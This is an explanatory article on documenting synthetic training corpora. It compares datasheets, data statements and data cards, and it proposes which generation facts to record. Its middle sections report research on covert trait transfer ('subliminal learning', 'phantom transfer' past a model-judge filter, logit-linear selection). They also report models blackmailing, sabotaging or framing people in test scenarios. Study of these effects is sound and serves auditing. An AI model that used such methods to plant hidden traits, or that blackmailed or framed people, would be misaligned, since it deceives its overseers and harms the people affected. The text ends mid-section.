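# Datasheets and data cards for synthetic training corpora

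## What are datasheets, data cards and synthetic corpora?

A language model learns from a training corpus, a very large body of text that developers cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Dataset documentation is the set of records that tell a corpus's users where the text came from, what it contains and what uses it suits. Datasheets, data statements and data cards are three formats that have shaped the practice. Their designers published them between 2018 and 2022 and mostly had in mind data from people and the world, such as photographs, film reviews, tweets and interviews.

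Much training text now comes from other models. A synthetic corpus is a body of training text written entirely or mostly by a model. The generation record is the part of its documentation that covers important facts such as which model wrote the text, what instructions that model received and which outputs the developer discarded. Can formats for human data record these facts? And does a record with every field filled in prove anything about the safety of a model trained on the text?

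### The three formats

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020; first draft March 2018) took its idea from electronics. Manufacturers supply every component, down to the simplest capacitor, with a sheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, because a variation that looks harmless in one part can have serious consequences in a whole circuit. Datasets had no equivalent, and to show the harm this could cause, Gebru and colleagues cited three commercial gender classifiers that were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but had error rates of up to 33% on darker-skinned women.

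A datasheet contains a dataset creator's written answers to a set of questions. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) count over fifty questions. They fall under seven headings that follow the life of a dataset. Motivation covers why the dataset exists, who made it and who funded it. Composition covers what a single instance is, how many there are, whether they are a sample of something larger, and what errors or redundancies they contain. Collection process covers how the creators acquired the data, over what period and at what cost, and how they paid the people who did the work. Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling covers what was done to the raw data and whether anyone kept a copy. Uses covers suitable and unsuitable tasks, distribution covers licences, and maintenance covers who will correct mistakes. Composition and collection process each include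 a block of questions for data about people, on matters such as consent and whether a reader could identify individuals, which creators of other datasets may skip.

Gebru and colleagues worded the datasheet questions to discourage yes/no answers. They did not want software to fill in the answers, because one purpose was to make creators reflect on their choices while they could still change them. In trials at two large American technology companies, product teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in their own section, so the later version spreads these questions across the other sections.

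*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) covers only language data. It borrows from psychology and medicine, where researchers report standard facts about the people they study. Bender and Friedman worried that a system trained on one population's language may fail, or do harm, when it is used with another's. A data statement therefore mostly describes people. Dataset creators record the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status of the speakers, a term that includes people who wrote the text, and of the annotators who labelled it. Under "speech situation" they give the time and place, the intended audience, and whether the language was spontaneous or edited. Other entries cover the reasons for choosing the texts, the language variety, the genre and topic, and the quality of any recording. If the dataset draws on older datasets, their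 data statements go in an appendix. The paper that introduces the dataset includes the full statement, and later papers include a summary of 60 to 100 words that refers readers to it. A workshop in 2020 led to a revised schema, which the Tech Policy Lab (2021) at the University of Washington released with a guide for writers.

Data cards originated at Google. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022), in *Data Cards*, define them as "structured summaries of essential facts about various aspects of ML datasets". Over 24 months they worked with 12 teams on 22 cards, and participants told them that documents meant to create transparency were opaque to anyone without the right background. Much of the format addresses that complaint. The researchers distinguish the producers of a dataset from the "agents" who read the card and decide whether to use the data, some of whom are reviewers with no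 technical training. They recommend a different document for users of the eventual product.

The template covers 31 themes, from funding to known skews in the data, and a team can treat each theme at several depths. For sensitive human attributes, a "telescope" question is whether the dataset contains any. A "periscope" question is whether the team collected them on purpose or a reader could merely infer them. A "microscope" question is why the team included them and how that might affect use. Software can often answer periscope questions by analysing the data, but microscope questions need someone who knows what the team decided and why. Pushkarna and colleagues also saw that producers often copied the finished card of a similar dataset instead of starting from the blank template, so errors in the first card passed into the copies, and that some producers wrote "N/A" when they were unsure.

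Sound documentation can also go unread. Fabris and colleagues cite several fairness studies that use sex as an attribute in experiments on the German Credit dataset, although published documentation shows that nobody can reliably recover it from the data.

### Making a synthetic corpus

Work on a synthetic corpus usually starts with seed data, which are the documents, topics or personas put into prompts to vary the output. Without seed data, a model tends to use a narrow range of phrasings. In *Tucano 2 Cool*, Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026) built a Portuguese synthetic corpus of 11.2 million samples and about 9.3 billion tokens using 15 seed datasets, including Wikipedia, legal documents and computer code.

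The seeds go into a prompt template, which is a prompt with fixed wording and slots for the seeds. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) publish their templates. One begins "Rewrite the document as a clear, step-by-step tutorial". Three others are prompts for a list of frequently asked questions, a table with one question about it, and a mathematical word problem with a worked solution. Niklaus and colleagues used those four templates to produce 1.35 billion samples from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages.

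The generator is the exact version of the model that writes the text. It can be small. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and needed about 14,700 hours of processor time on NVIDIA H100 chips. Corrêa and colleagues used three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, with the largest writing detailed mathematical reasoning and the smallest doing simpler jobs such as summarising poor web pages.

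The model that generates a synthetic corpus may itself have been trained on generated text. *It's All Training* (2026), by researchers at the company PleIAs and several European universities, describes how they made a corpus named SYNTH in two stages. They first used examples from a leading large model to fine-tune two smaller models, one that writes questions and one that writes reasoning and answers. They then ran the small models at scale. A datasheet that named only the small models would be accurate but would omit the large model that supplied their examples.

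Next comes sampling. A generator writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the software turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the token. Sampling settings are the values that govern this draw. The best known is temperature, T, which rescales the scores z before they become probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, which makes the text more predictable. Raising it to 2 changes them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so unusual words appear more often. A second setting, top-p, removes the least likely tokens. With top-p at 0.8 and temperature at 1, the software keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.8. Here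 it keeps the first two, rescales them to 0.67 and 0.33, and excludes the third. Two runs with the same generator and prompts but different settings can therefore produce noticeably different corpora.

Some of the output is unusable, so developers filter it with a simple rule, a trained classifier or another model acting as a judge. Corrêa and colleagues removed samples containing characters from outside the Latin script, because their generators often drifted into Chinese. They also searched for runs of 8 to 32 tokens that matched benchmark tests, to keep test questions out of the training data.

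Models can do most of the quality checking. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a corpus in twelve Indian languages for which a model translated full English documents. The chip maker NVIDIA kept each translation that passed a quality check, either at once or after a rewrite. People reviewed only a sample of the translations, and NVIDIA used their findings to improve the prompts and checks.

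Deduplication removes exact copies, which are easy to find, and near copies, which developers detect with methods such as MinHash. MinHash estimates how many short sequences two documents share, and Corrêa and colleagues applied it to their web text. Documents that are alike in milder ways can survive this step. Niklaus and colleagues found that 7,619 of 10,000 outputs from one version of the Qwen 3 model opened with the same word, "Problem:".

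Finally, the developer mixes the generated text into the training corpus. Niklaus and colleagues used half generated text and half original web text by default in their experiments. Large developers combine many more sources. NVIDIA reports in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) that web text, with natural and synthetic pages counted together, supplied about 49% of the tokens in the first phase of a 20-trillion-token training run and about 38% in the second. Developers also reuse corpora that others have published. According to *Motif 3* (2026), about 70% of that model's 12.5-trillion-token corpus came from NVIDIA's public releases, which also contain both natural and generated text. A developer who reuses a corpus in this way depends on someone else's record of how the text was generated.

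Recent synthetic corpora vary widely in size. At the small end, PleIAs trained its BAGUETTOTRON models only on SYNTH, which has almost 80 billion tokens of generated text. The data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for the Trinity family of open models, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026). About 6.5 trillion of these were rephrased web text. The largest Trinity model trained on 17 trillion tokens in all, but the section on its data does not give the generated share.

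### Kinds of generated text

Rewritten web text keeps the information in a source page but changes its form. Niklaus and colleagues released FinePhrase, a corpus of 486 billion tokens made up entirely of such text. In principle, an auditor who has the source page can compare it with the rewritten version and look for what the generator added or lost.

That comparison cannot be made for text written from scratch, because a seed supplies at most a topic or an audience and the content comes from what the generator learned in training. Synthetic textbooks, the standard example, dominated the corpus of Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. According to *It's All Training*, a later project, Cosmopedia, reproduced the recipe openly. The boundary is not sharp. The Portuguese corpus of Corrêa and colleagues, for example, contains children's stories and invented email exchanges alongside summaries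 of real legal texts.

Question-answer pairs teach a model both facts and the habit of answering. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes one dataset for which NVIDIA extracted factual statements from Wikipedia articles. It names the version of Qwen3 that NVIDIA then prompted to write a short-answer or multiple-choice question from each statement and its context. A corpus in which every question has a confident answer teaches a model always to give one, so in SYNTH the target is a refusal, a correction or a hedge in 20% of the rows for the main task.

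Developers also use synthetic documents to shape a model's character. They might have a generator write stories, essays or reference articles in which an AI system behaves as they wish, then train a model on them in the hope that it will behave the same way. NVIDIA used a less direct method for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, having a Qwen3 model write out the reasoning behind the answers to multiple-choice questions about moral situations. The seed data for SYNTH include a set of 130 documents, some of which describe the model itself. Such text matters for safety because its purpose is to change how the model acts.

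### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and rail wrote safety cases long before AI developers became interested in them. The main claim might be that a model cannot give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones and explains why the main claim holds if they do. Evidence such as test results, measurements and records of the system's development supports the smallest claims.

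A record of training data could serve as evidence about a model, because what a model knows and how it behaves depend in large part on what it trained on. If a developer can show that a synthetic corpus contains nothing on how to make a pathogen more dangerous, or that a filter removed the samples in which an AI system deceives its user, that gives some reason to think the corpus did not teach the model such knowledge or behavior. The model may still have learned it elsewhere, and the record would count for little if it were wrong. Gebru and colleagues write that datasheets are "not intended to serve as verification or proof of a dataset's composition", so a developer who puts a datasheet or data card into a safety case needs some further reason to believe it.

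## Which facts about a generated corpus affect the model trained on it?

A fact belongs in a generation record if changing it alone would change the model trained on the text. Researchers have tested this for generators, prompts and filters, and less often for sampling settings. Most of these experiments used small models or simple traits, so they show that a fact can matter but give only a rough idea of how much it matters in a large training run.

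### The generator

A model can acquire a trait from text that has no visible connection to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in July 2025 and named it subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026. They call the generator the "teacher" and the model trained on its output the "student".

Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They gave the teacher a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request) that began "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." They then had the teacher continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, which left 10,000 examples. The student started from the same weights as the teacher and trained on those examples without the system prompt.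 The researchers then asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 ways.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports two students, trained with the same design and 25,800 examples, that differed only in training method. One named the cat 3% of the time and the other 87%. The first was trained with full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change. The second was trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. The correction's rank, a number that limits how complicated it can be, was 1, the lowest possible.

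Nief and colleagues found the strongest transfer at middle ranks and none under full fine-tuning, and concluded that the effect is a by-product of LoRA. Feng and colleagues dispute this because the comparison used one learning rate, the step size of training, for every rank. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred most. Full fine-tuning on 500,000 examples also transferred the preference strongly. Their account has better support, because *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also reports transfer with full fine-tuning, in a different and much smaller model. The same file can therefore have almost no effect in one training run and a large effect in another, and Feng and colleagues advise auditors of synthetic data to consider how a developer will use it.

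Cloud and colleagues believed the effect needs a teacher and student built on the same base model. Tang and colleagues tested this with Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models. For each pairing, they trained many students on numbers generated by a biased teacher and many controls on numbers the same teacher generated before it had the bias. The table gives the share of students that beat every control, and the median rise in the probability of the target animal among those students.

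| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base model accounts for most of the effect but is not necessary for it. One student gained 61 points from a teacher with different starting weights and a different data order. In Pythia, however, the strongest results across models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general command of language. Developers have more reason for caution when they read that a corpus came from a model related to their own than when it came from an unrelated one.

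Several explanations of the mechanism are compatible with one another. Two teachers with different traits would write most of a text identically, and researchers call the few tokens where they differ divergence tokens. *Imprinting* (2026) compares harm-accepting and harm-avoiding versions of Qwen3-32B and finds that these tokens make up about 2% of positions. For the harm-avoiding version, they cluster on function words (small grammatical words), so a search for words about safety would miss them. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measures how much more likely a trait makes each token. In text from a teacher with a malicious trait, five tokens per sequence accounted for about 71% of the total difference.

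Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student learns a direction in its internal activations that imitates the teacher's system prompt. Traits that such a direction could not induce by itself, such as a liking for raccoons or frogs, did not transfer. The directions also fitted text from their own model best, which would explain why a shared base matters. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number came first in a reply. Students of three Pythia models still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo.

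The effect extends to traits other than a harmless fondness for cats. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to count letters, had it answer ordinary instructions, and trained a copy of the original model on the answers. The copy became better at counting letters. A control copy, trained on answers from a model without the counting training, stayed at the original accuracy of 26.6%. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports transfer through Python code, chemical symbols and worked mathematics as well as numbers, and finds that a student model's liking for related things rises along with the trait. Because the text may look ordinary, the identity of the generator can be the only warning a user of the corpus gets.

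Generators also differ in the quality of their text, and size does not reliably predict it. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) used three sizes of Llama 3 to rewrite web pages with the same prompts, then trained identical models on the results. Text from the 8-billion-parameter model consistently worked better than text from the 3-billion one. Text from the 70-billion model worked no better than text from the 8-billion one, and in one of two rewriting styles it was consistently worse.

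### What "version" has to mean

A model's public name seldom identifies one set of weights. Tang and colleagues found that some checkpoints, the snapshots developers save during training, are good teachers but poor students, while others are the reverse. Training on numbers generated by one early checkpoint of Pythia-160M shifted later checkpoints more than it shifted the early one. The name "Pythia-160M" alone would therefore be too vague to identify that generator.

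Labels can also be wrong. Tang and colleagues found that a set of public models, released as having different random starting weights, did not have them, and had to train replacements. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, identifies which weights a developer ran, but it cannot correct a mistaken account of how those weights were produced.

A generator's fine-tuning data can also affect the model trained on its output. Tang and colleagues trained teacher models on synthetic documents that expressed a preference for bears, and varied where in each document the preference appeared. The teachers liked bears about equally whether it appeared at the start or the end, but student models acquired much less of the preference when it appeared at the start. The students learned from the teachers' token probabilities rather than from text the teachers wrote, so the result may not carry over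 fully to a corpus. It still suggests that testing a generator's opinions does not replace listing its fine-tuning data, including any that an earlier generator wrote.

The system prompt is also part of the model's version. In the cat experiments, the teacher and student started with identical weights and differed only in the teacher's instruction to love cats, so a record with a correct checksum but no system prompt would omit the cause of the effect.

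The text around each training example can also affect the trained model. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. When both training and testing used a system prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT, one student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers. With Qwen's default prompt for both, the figure was 20.8%. When a student was trained with the ChatGPT prompt and tested with the Qwen prompt, the figure was 0.9%. Users of a corpus therefore need to know whether its rows include a system prompt, and a test under a different prompt may fail to reveal the trait.

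Hosted models raise a further problem because the developer who generates the text never holds the weights. A provider can point an alias, a short name for a model, at newer weights without changing the name, or withdraw a model altogether. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), researchers who had given chatbots a physics test wanted to repeat their runs at another temperature. Google had deprecated gemini-3-pro-preview on 9 March 2026, so they had to use its successor, and any difference in the results could have come from the temperature or the model.

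An open model's output can vary with the company that hosts it. For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) sent economics problems to 38 models through OpenRouter, a gateway that by default spreads requests for one model across several hosting companies. One host of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 cut off responses at about 4,000 tokens and another at about 16,000. Akimitsu excluded the first host because the hardest problems drew the longest reasoning, so the lower limit would have affected them most. A developer who generated a corpus without checking for such limits could lose many of its longest documents, and a list of filters would not explain why they were missing.

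When a developer holds the weights, "version" should mean the exact file, its numerical precision and the system prompt. For a hosted model, it should mean the full identifier, the provider, the host, the dates of the run and the system prompt. The second description is weaker because nobody outside the provider can confirm that the weights stayed the same during the run.

### Prompts and seed data

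Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, to compare rephrased web pages with textbook-style text. They rephrased the pages either in the style of a good encyclopaedia or as questions and answers, and produced the textbook chapters from keywords or outlines drawn from web pages. The same 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral generated all the text in the main experiments, so differences in the results came from the prompts and seeds.

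The main measure was validation loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. Rephrased text alone trained models no faster than ordinary web text. At larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than those trained on web text alone. Textbook-style text alone gave notably higher loss than web text. Models trained on a mixture with one third textbook-style text overtook those trained only on web text after about 20 billion tokens, but models trained with two thirds stayed behind.

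Kang and colleagues found that the best share of encyclopaedic rewrites was about 30% across the scales they tested. The best share of textbook-style text was often below 5% in small runs and grew with scale. The label "synthetic" is therefore too broad to predict even whether a corpus will help or harm a model, and a corpus that improves a model in one proportion can make it worse in another. The study measured prediction, not safety or honesty, and its largest model was far smaller than a commercial one. The paper is also a small example of the recording problem, since its main text describes the sampling parameters as "standard" and the filtering as "light" and leaves the details to an appendix.

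In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, Claude's developer, tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional scenarios that tempt an AI system to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model initially misbehaved in 22% of trials on average.

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to lower the rate by training on similar scenarios. They generated about 10,000 transcripts and used a model as a judge to keep only those in which the assistant resisted temptation. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated responses to the same kind of scenario with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, and deleted the instructions before training. The best version of those instructions lowered the rate to about 3%. The assistant behaves well in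 every transcript in both datasets. The instructions made the assistant reason more about ethics in its responses, but they appear nowhere in the finished data, so only a record of how the data was generated can preserve them.

In another dataset, the user rather than the assistant faces an ethical dilemma, such as a copyright dispute, and asks for advice. The assistant gives a thoughtful reply in line with the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Training on three million tokens of this advice improved test results as much as training on about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The improvement also generalized better. The model trained on the advice had the best overall score on a separate automated audit of many kinds of misconduct, whereas training on the test-like scenarios had not reduced misconduct on audits outside the test.

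The subject matter of the advice data probably doesn't explain its effect by itself. In the last step of the advice pipeline, Claude reread each conversation beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply. A model trained on data made without this step misbehaved in 19% of trials, hardly better than before training. A record that described the dataset as "advice on ethical dilemmas, written by Claude Sonnet 4" would fit the data with or without the rewriting step.

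Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents instead of conversations. Training on articles about the constitution and stories in which AI systems behave admirably cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. When the researchers rewrote documents as chats, the models recalled the content less well. In a related test, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. All these experiments used one company's models and mostly its own tests, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why documents work better. The results are still strong evidence that the record should include the kind of document, the hidden instructions and the rewriting steps.

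Sometimes the template does not contain the full prompt. *Design and evaluation of an agentic workflow for crisis-related synthetic tweet datasets* (Delos Reyes, Douglas and Kitamoto, 2026) describes a workflow that generated tweets about earthquakes and checked each for the right place, the right level of damage and enough variety. When a tweet failed, the software added it to the prompt with a note about the fault and asked for another attempt. After several rounds, the prompt included the generator's rejected drafts and was different for every tweet.

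### Sampling settings

Temperature divides every token's score (pᵢ ∝ exp(zᵢ / T)), so the ratio between two tokens' probabilities at temperature T is their ratio at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T. If one token has a probability of 90% at T = 1 and the other has 10%, the ratio is 9 to 1. At T = 0.7, the ratio becomes 9 to the power 1/0.7, or about 23 to 1, and the rarer token's probability falls to about 4%.

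The difference grows over a document. If an unusual argument requires the rarer choice at three such points, it appears in 1 document in 1,000 at T = 1 and in about 1 in 14,000 at T = 0.7. A corpus of 10 million documents would contain roughly 10,000 examples at T = 1 and 700 at T = 0.7.

Top-p can remove the rarer continuation. With top-p at 0.95 and T = 1, the more likely token has only 90% of the probability, so the software keeps both. At T = 0.7 the more likely token has almost 96%, and if the software applies temperature first, as is usual, it discards the other one. If a record gives top-p without temperature, a reader cannot tell whether the rarer continuation could occur.

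There is less direct evidence that these settings affect the trained model. Nief and colleagues varied the teacher's temperature and found that a liking for cats transferred best when the teacher always chose its most likely token, while a liking for eagles transferred better at higher temperatures. They suspect that some traits show in the teacher's top choice and others in how it spreads probability over several numbers, and that a low temperature hides the second kind. The random seed, which sets the starting point for random draws, also mattered much more during generation than during the student's training. Outside training, *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) found only limited differences when three models answered survey questions at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. Answers on a four-point scale leave little room for variety,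 so long documents may well be more sensitive to temperature.

The same temperature setting can produce different amounts of randomness in different models. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues note that providers implement temperature on their own scales. Two models can also have very different probabilities before temperature is applied, so a model that gives its first choice 99% will repeat itself at a setting where another model varies freely. Leaving the setting blank does not solve this, because defaults differ between providers and can change over time, as *LLM Code Smells* (2026) warns programmers. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) lists a default of 0.3 for one version of DeepSeek V3 and 0.6 for a version of DeepSeek R1.

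A provider may also ignore the requested temperature. Akimitsu requested a temperature of 1.5 from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 through OpenRouter, which dropped the value without notice and returned a normal reply. OpenAI's own interface would have returned an error, because its reasoning models do not support the setting. DeepSeek's documentation states that R1 accepts a temperature but disregards it. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) describes a request to Kimi K2.5 for a temperature of 0.5, through a gateway that did not report the value applied. The model's developer lists the temperature as fixed. Someone who copies "temperature 0.5" from their code into a data card could therefore be wrong without knowing it. The record should give the value requested and, if known, the value applied.

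### Filters

Suppose a developer generates 10 million documents and 200,000 of them (2%) are faulty, perhaps because they contain invented facts. A filter removes 90% of the faulty documents and 10% of the 9.8 million sound ones.

| | Generated | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 200,000 | 180,000 | 20,000 |
| Sound | 9,800,000 | 980,000 | 8,820,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 1,160,000 | 8,840,000 |

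The filter reduces the faulty share from 2% to about 0.23%, but 20,000 faulty documents remain, and about 84% of the documents it removed were sound. If the sound documents it rejects have something in common, such as a dialect or an unusual opinion, the corpus also loses much of that material.

A reader learns none of this from the word "filtered" and little more from the number of documents removed. A worse filter that catches only 30% of the faulty documents and removes about 11.2% of the sound ones would also keep 8.84 million documents, but 140,000 of them would be faulty, seven times as many. To tell the two filters apart, a reader needs both error rates, meaning the share of faulty documents that each filter misses and the share of sound documents that it rejects.

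Those rates come from samples, so the record should also give the sample sizes. Among 1,000 documents drawn at random before filtering, only about 20 would be faulty, which is weak evidence for saying that the filter catches 90%. The finished corpus is just as hard to check, because a reviewer who read 1,000 of the kept documents would expect to find about two faulty ones, and would find none roughly one time in ten.

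Error rates also depend on the judge that decides what counts as faulty. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* that scoring and filtering with language models introduces biases specific to the judging model. Kutasov and colleagues encountered this when they selected transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used to score responses in training. The results were even worse than with the simple judge, and they believe the preference model could not recognise good behaviour in those scenarios.

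A model can influence even a filter that looks like a simple rule. Delos Reyes and colleagues checked the damage level in each synthetic tweet against the five most similar real tweets, but Google's Gemma 3 had labeled the damage in those real tweets. Depending on the earthquake, about 30% to 80% of synthetic tweets passed each of the checks on place and damage. These pass rates are useful to report, though they measure agreement with Gemma's labels as much as accuracy.

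Some traits survive a filter designed to remove them. In a variant of subliminal learning that Andrew Draganov and colleagues call phantom transfer, a teacher model with a hidden preference, for example for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary instructions. Rules and a model judge are then used to remove every answer that refers to the target of the preference. The judge is told the target and instructed to flag even subtle signs of it. Feng and colleagues trained student models on the remaining answers, and the students still acquired the preference. They also report that later investigators found faint traces of the preference in the text, and that people and models could often identify the preference by reading the text. The filter therefore missed more than its strict instructions would suggest, and a safety argument that cited those instructions without a measured error rate would be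 weak.

A filter can even introduce a trait that no generator wrote into the text. Feng and colleagues also studied logit-linear selection, a method from Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues that picks examples from an existing dataset. Each example has a prompt p, a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. The method scores it by asking how much a system prompt s, such as "You really love owls", would shift a model π towards the preferred response:

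w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

If the preferred response is twice as likely as the rejected one without the owl prompt and three times as likely with it, the example's score is w = log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. The developer keeps the examples with the highest scores and trains a student to favour the preferred responses. Under suitable training settings, the student starts to bring up owls, even though no one edited the examples. A record that listed the original dataset and called the result "a high-quality subset" would be true, but it would omit that the examples were selected using the owl prompt, which is what caused the student's behaviour.

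### The facts a generation record needs

The experiments support the following entries. The sampling entries draw partly on a reporting checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, which also covers numerical precision. A developer who does not know a value should record it as unknown.

| Fact | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Generator | Exact weights with a checksum, or the provider, host, full identifier and dates of use; numerical precision; base model; fine-tuning data, including any text from earlier generators |
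| Prompts | Complete system prompt and template; anything the software added during the run, such as notes on rejected drafts; any instructions deleted before training |
| Seed data | Source, version and method of selection; whether the generator saw whole documents or only topics and outlines |
| Order of work | Every drafting, reviewing and rewriting step, with the model and prompt for each |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, top-p, top-k (a fixed limit on the number of candidate tokens), repetition penalties, length limit, stop sequences, reasoning setting and random seeds; values requested and values applied |
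| Filters | Each rule, threshold or judge in order, with the judge's version and prompt; documents before and after; shares of faulty and sound documents removed, with the sample sizes and the method of labelling |
| Finished corpus | Number of unique documents and tokens; kinds of text; any system prompt or chat formatting in the rows |
| Use in training | Share of the training mixture; training method; models on which the developer tested the corpus, and their relation to the generator |

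## Can the established formats hold these facts?

Datasheets, data statements and data cards all include open questions and space for further comments, so a determined developer could fit almost any fact into them. A more useful test is whether answering every question carefully would produce a generation record.

### A datasheet for ten million documents

The filter example began with 10 million generated documents and kept 8.84 million. Suppose a company had a hosted model write all 10 million as short explanations of school science. Each prompt gave the model a topic and told it to write as an invented teacher, such as a 58-year-old physics teacher in Lagos. The company set the temperature to 0.7 and used a smaller model from the generator's family as the judge. The company then answered Gebru and colleagues' questions. The table gives the opening words of the most relevant questions.

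| Datasheet question | The company's answer |
|---|---|
| "What do the instances that comprise the dataset represent" | Explanations of science topics for schools |
| "Does the dataset contain all possible instances or is it a sample" | A sample of what the model wrote, and an unrepresentative one, because we removed faulty documents |
| "Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies" | Yes, some documents contain invented facts |
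| "How was the data associated with each instance acquired?" | A language model derived it from a list of topics, and a second model checked it |
| "What mechanisms or procedures were used to collect the data" | A software API; engineers read 200 trial outputs before the full run |
| "Over what timeframe was the data collected?" | 2 to 20 March 2026, the same period in which the model wrote the text |
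| "Who was involved in the data collection process" | Two engineers on salary |
| "Does the dataset relate to people?" | No |
| "Was any preprocessing/cleaning/labeling of the data done" | We removed documents that a model judged faulty |
| "Was the 'raw' data saved" | Yes |

Most of these answers are accurate, and a busy team might give any of them. But they omit which model wrote the text, what instructions it received and what temperature was used. They also omit how many documents the filter removed, how often it was wrong, and the fact that the judge and the generator were related.

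Gebru and colleagues write that datasheets are not intended for data provenance or version tracking, and that their questions may not cover the most important facts in a particular field. As a secondary aim, they hope researchers could use a datasheet to reconstruct a dataset they cannot obtain, but nobody could produce a similar corpus from the company's answers.

Some of the questions suit a generated corpus well. Gebru and colleagues list the removal of instances as an example of preprocessing, so a developer can describe the filter there. The question of whether the raw data was saved also fits, because the raw output includes the rejected documents, which users of the corpus never see. In this example, an auditor who read 100 rejected documents would find about 84 sound ones and see that the filter was discarding good text. In a longer pipeline, however, "raw" could also mean the first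 drafts that a model later rewrote, so a developer who kept the drafts but deleted the rejected documents could still answer yes.

The datasheet's question about the computing resources and energy that collection required applies unchanged to generation. Its question about restrictions that third parties impose on the data covers a model provider's terms of use. A third question, about external resources, includes whether anyone guarantees that they will "exist, and remain constant, over time". A reader would want to know this about a hosted generator, but the question is about resources on which the dataset relies, such as linked websites, and the company could correctly reply that its finished text no longer needs the model.

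The question about timeframe produces a misleading answer. Gebru and colleagues ask whether the data was created before it was collected, as with old news articles. In the example, both dates are March 2026, but the generator's knowledge ends with its training data, perhaps a year earlier, and the list of topics has its own date. A document that describes the "latest" space telescope could already be out of date when the model writes it.

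"Datasheets for Datasets" asks who collected the data, giving students, crowdworkers and contractors as examples, and how much they were paid. If two engineers at a company started the run that generated a synthetic corpus, the company can answer by naming them. That answer leaves out everyone whose writing the generator learned from, although they had far more influence on the text.

Consent is even harder to document. The company answered that its dataset does not relate to people because the teachers are invented, which let it skip every question about notice and consent. That answer may be wrong, because language models sometimes repeat names and personal details from their training data, and seed documents can contain them too. The data card template handles this better because its questions about sensitive data also cover details collected unintentionally.

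### Speakers who do not exist

The first problem with data statements is the term "speaker", which Bender and Friedman defined in 2018 as the individual who produced a piece of language. No individual produced the science explanations.

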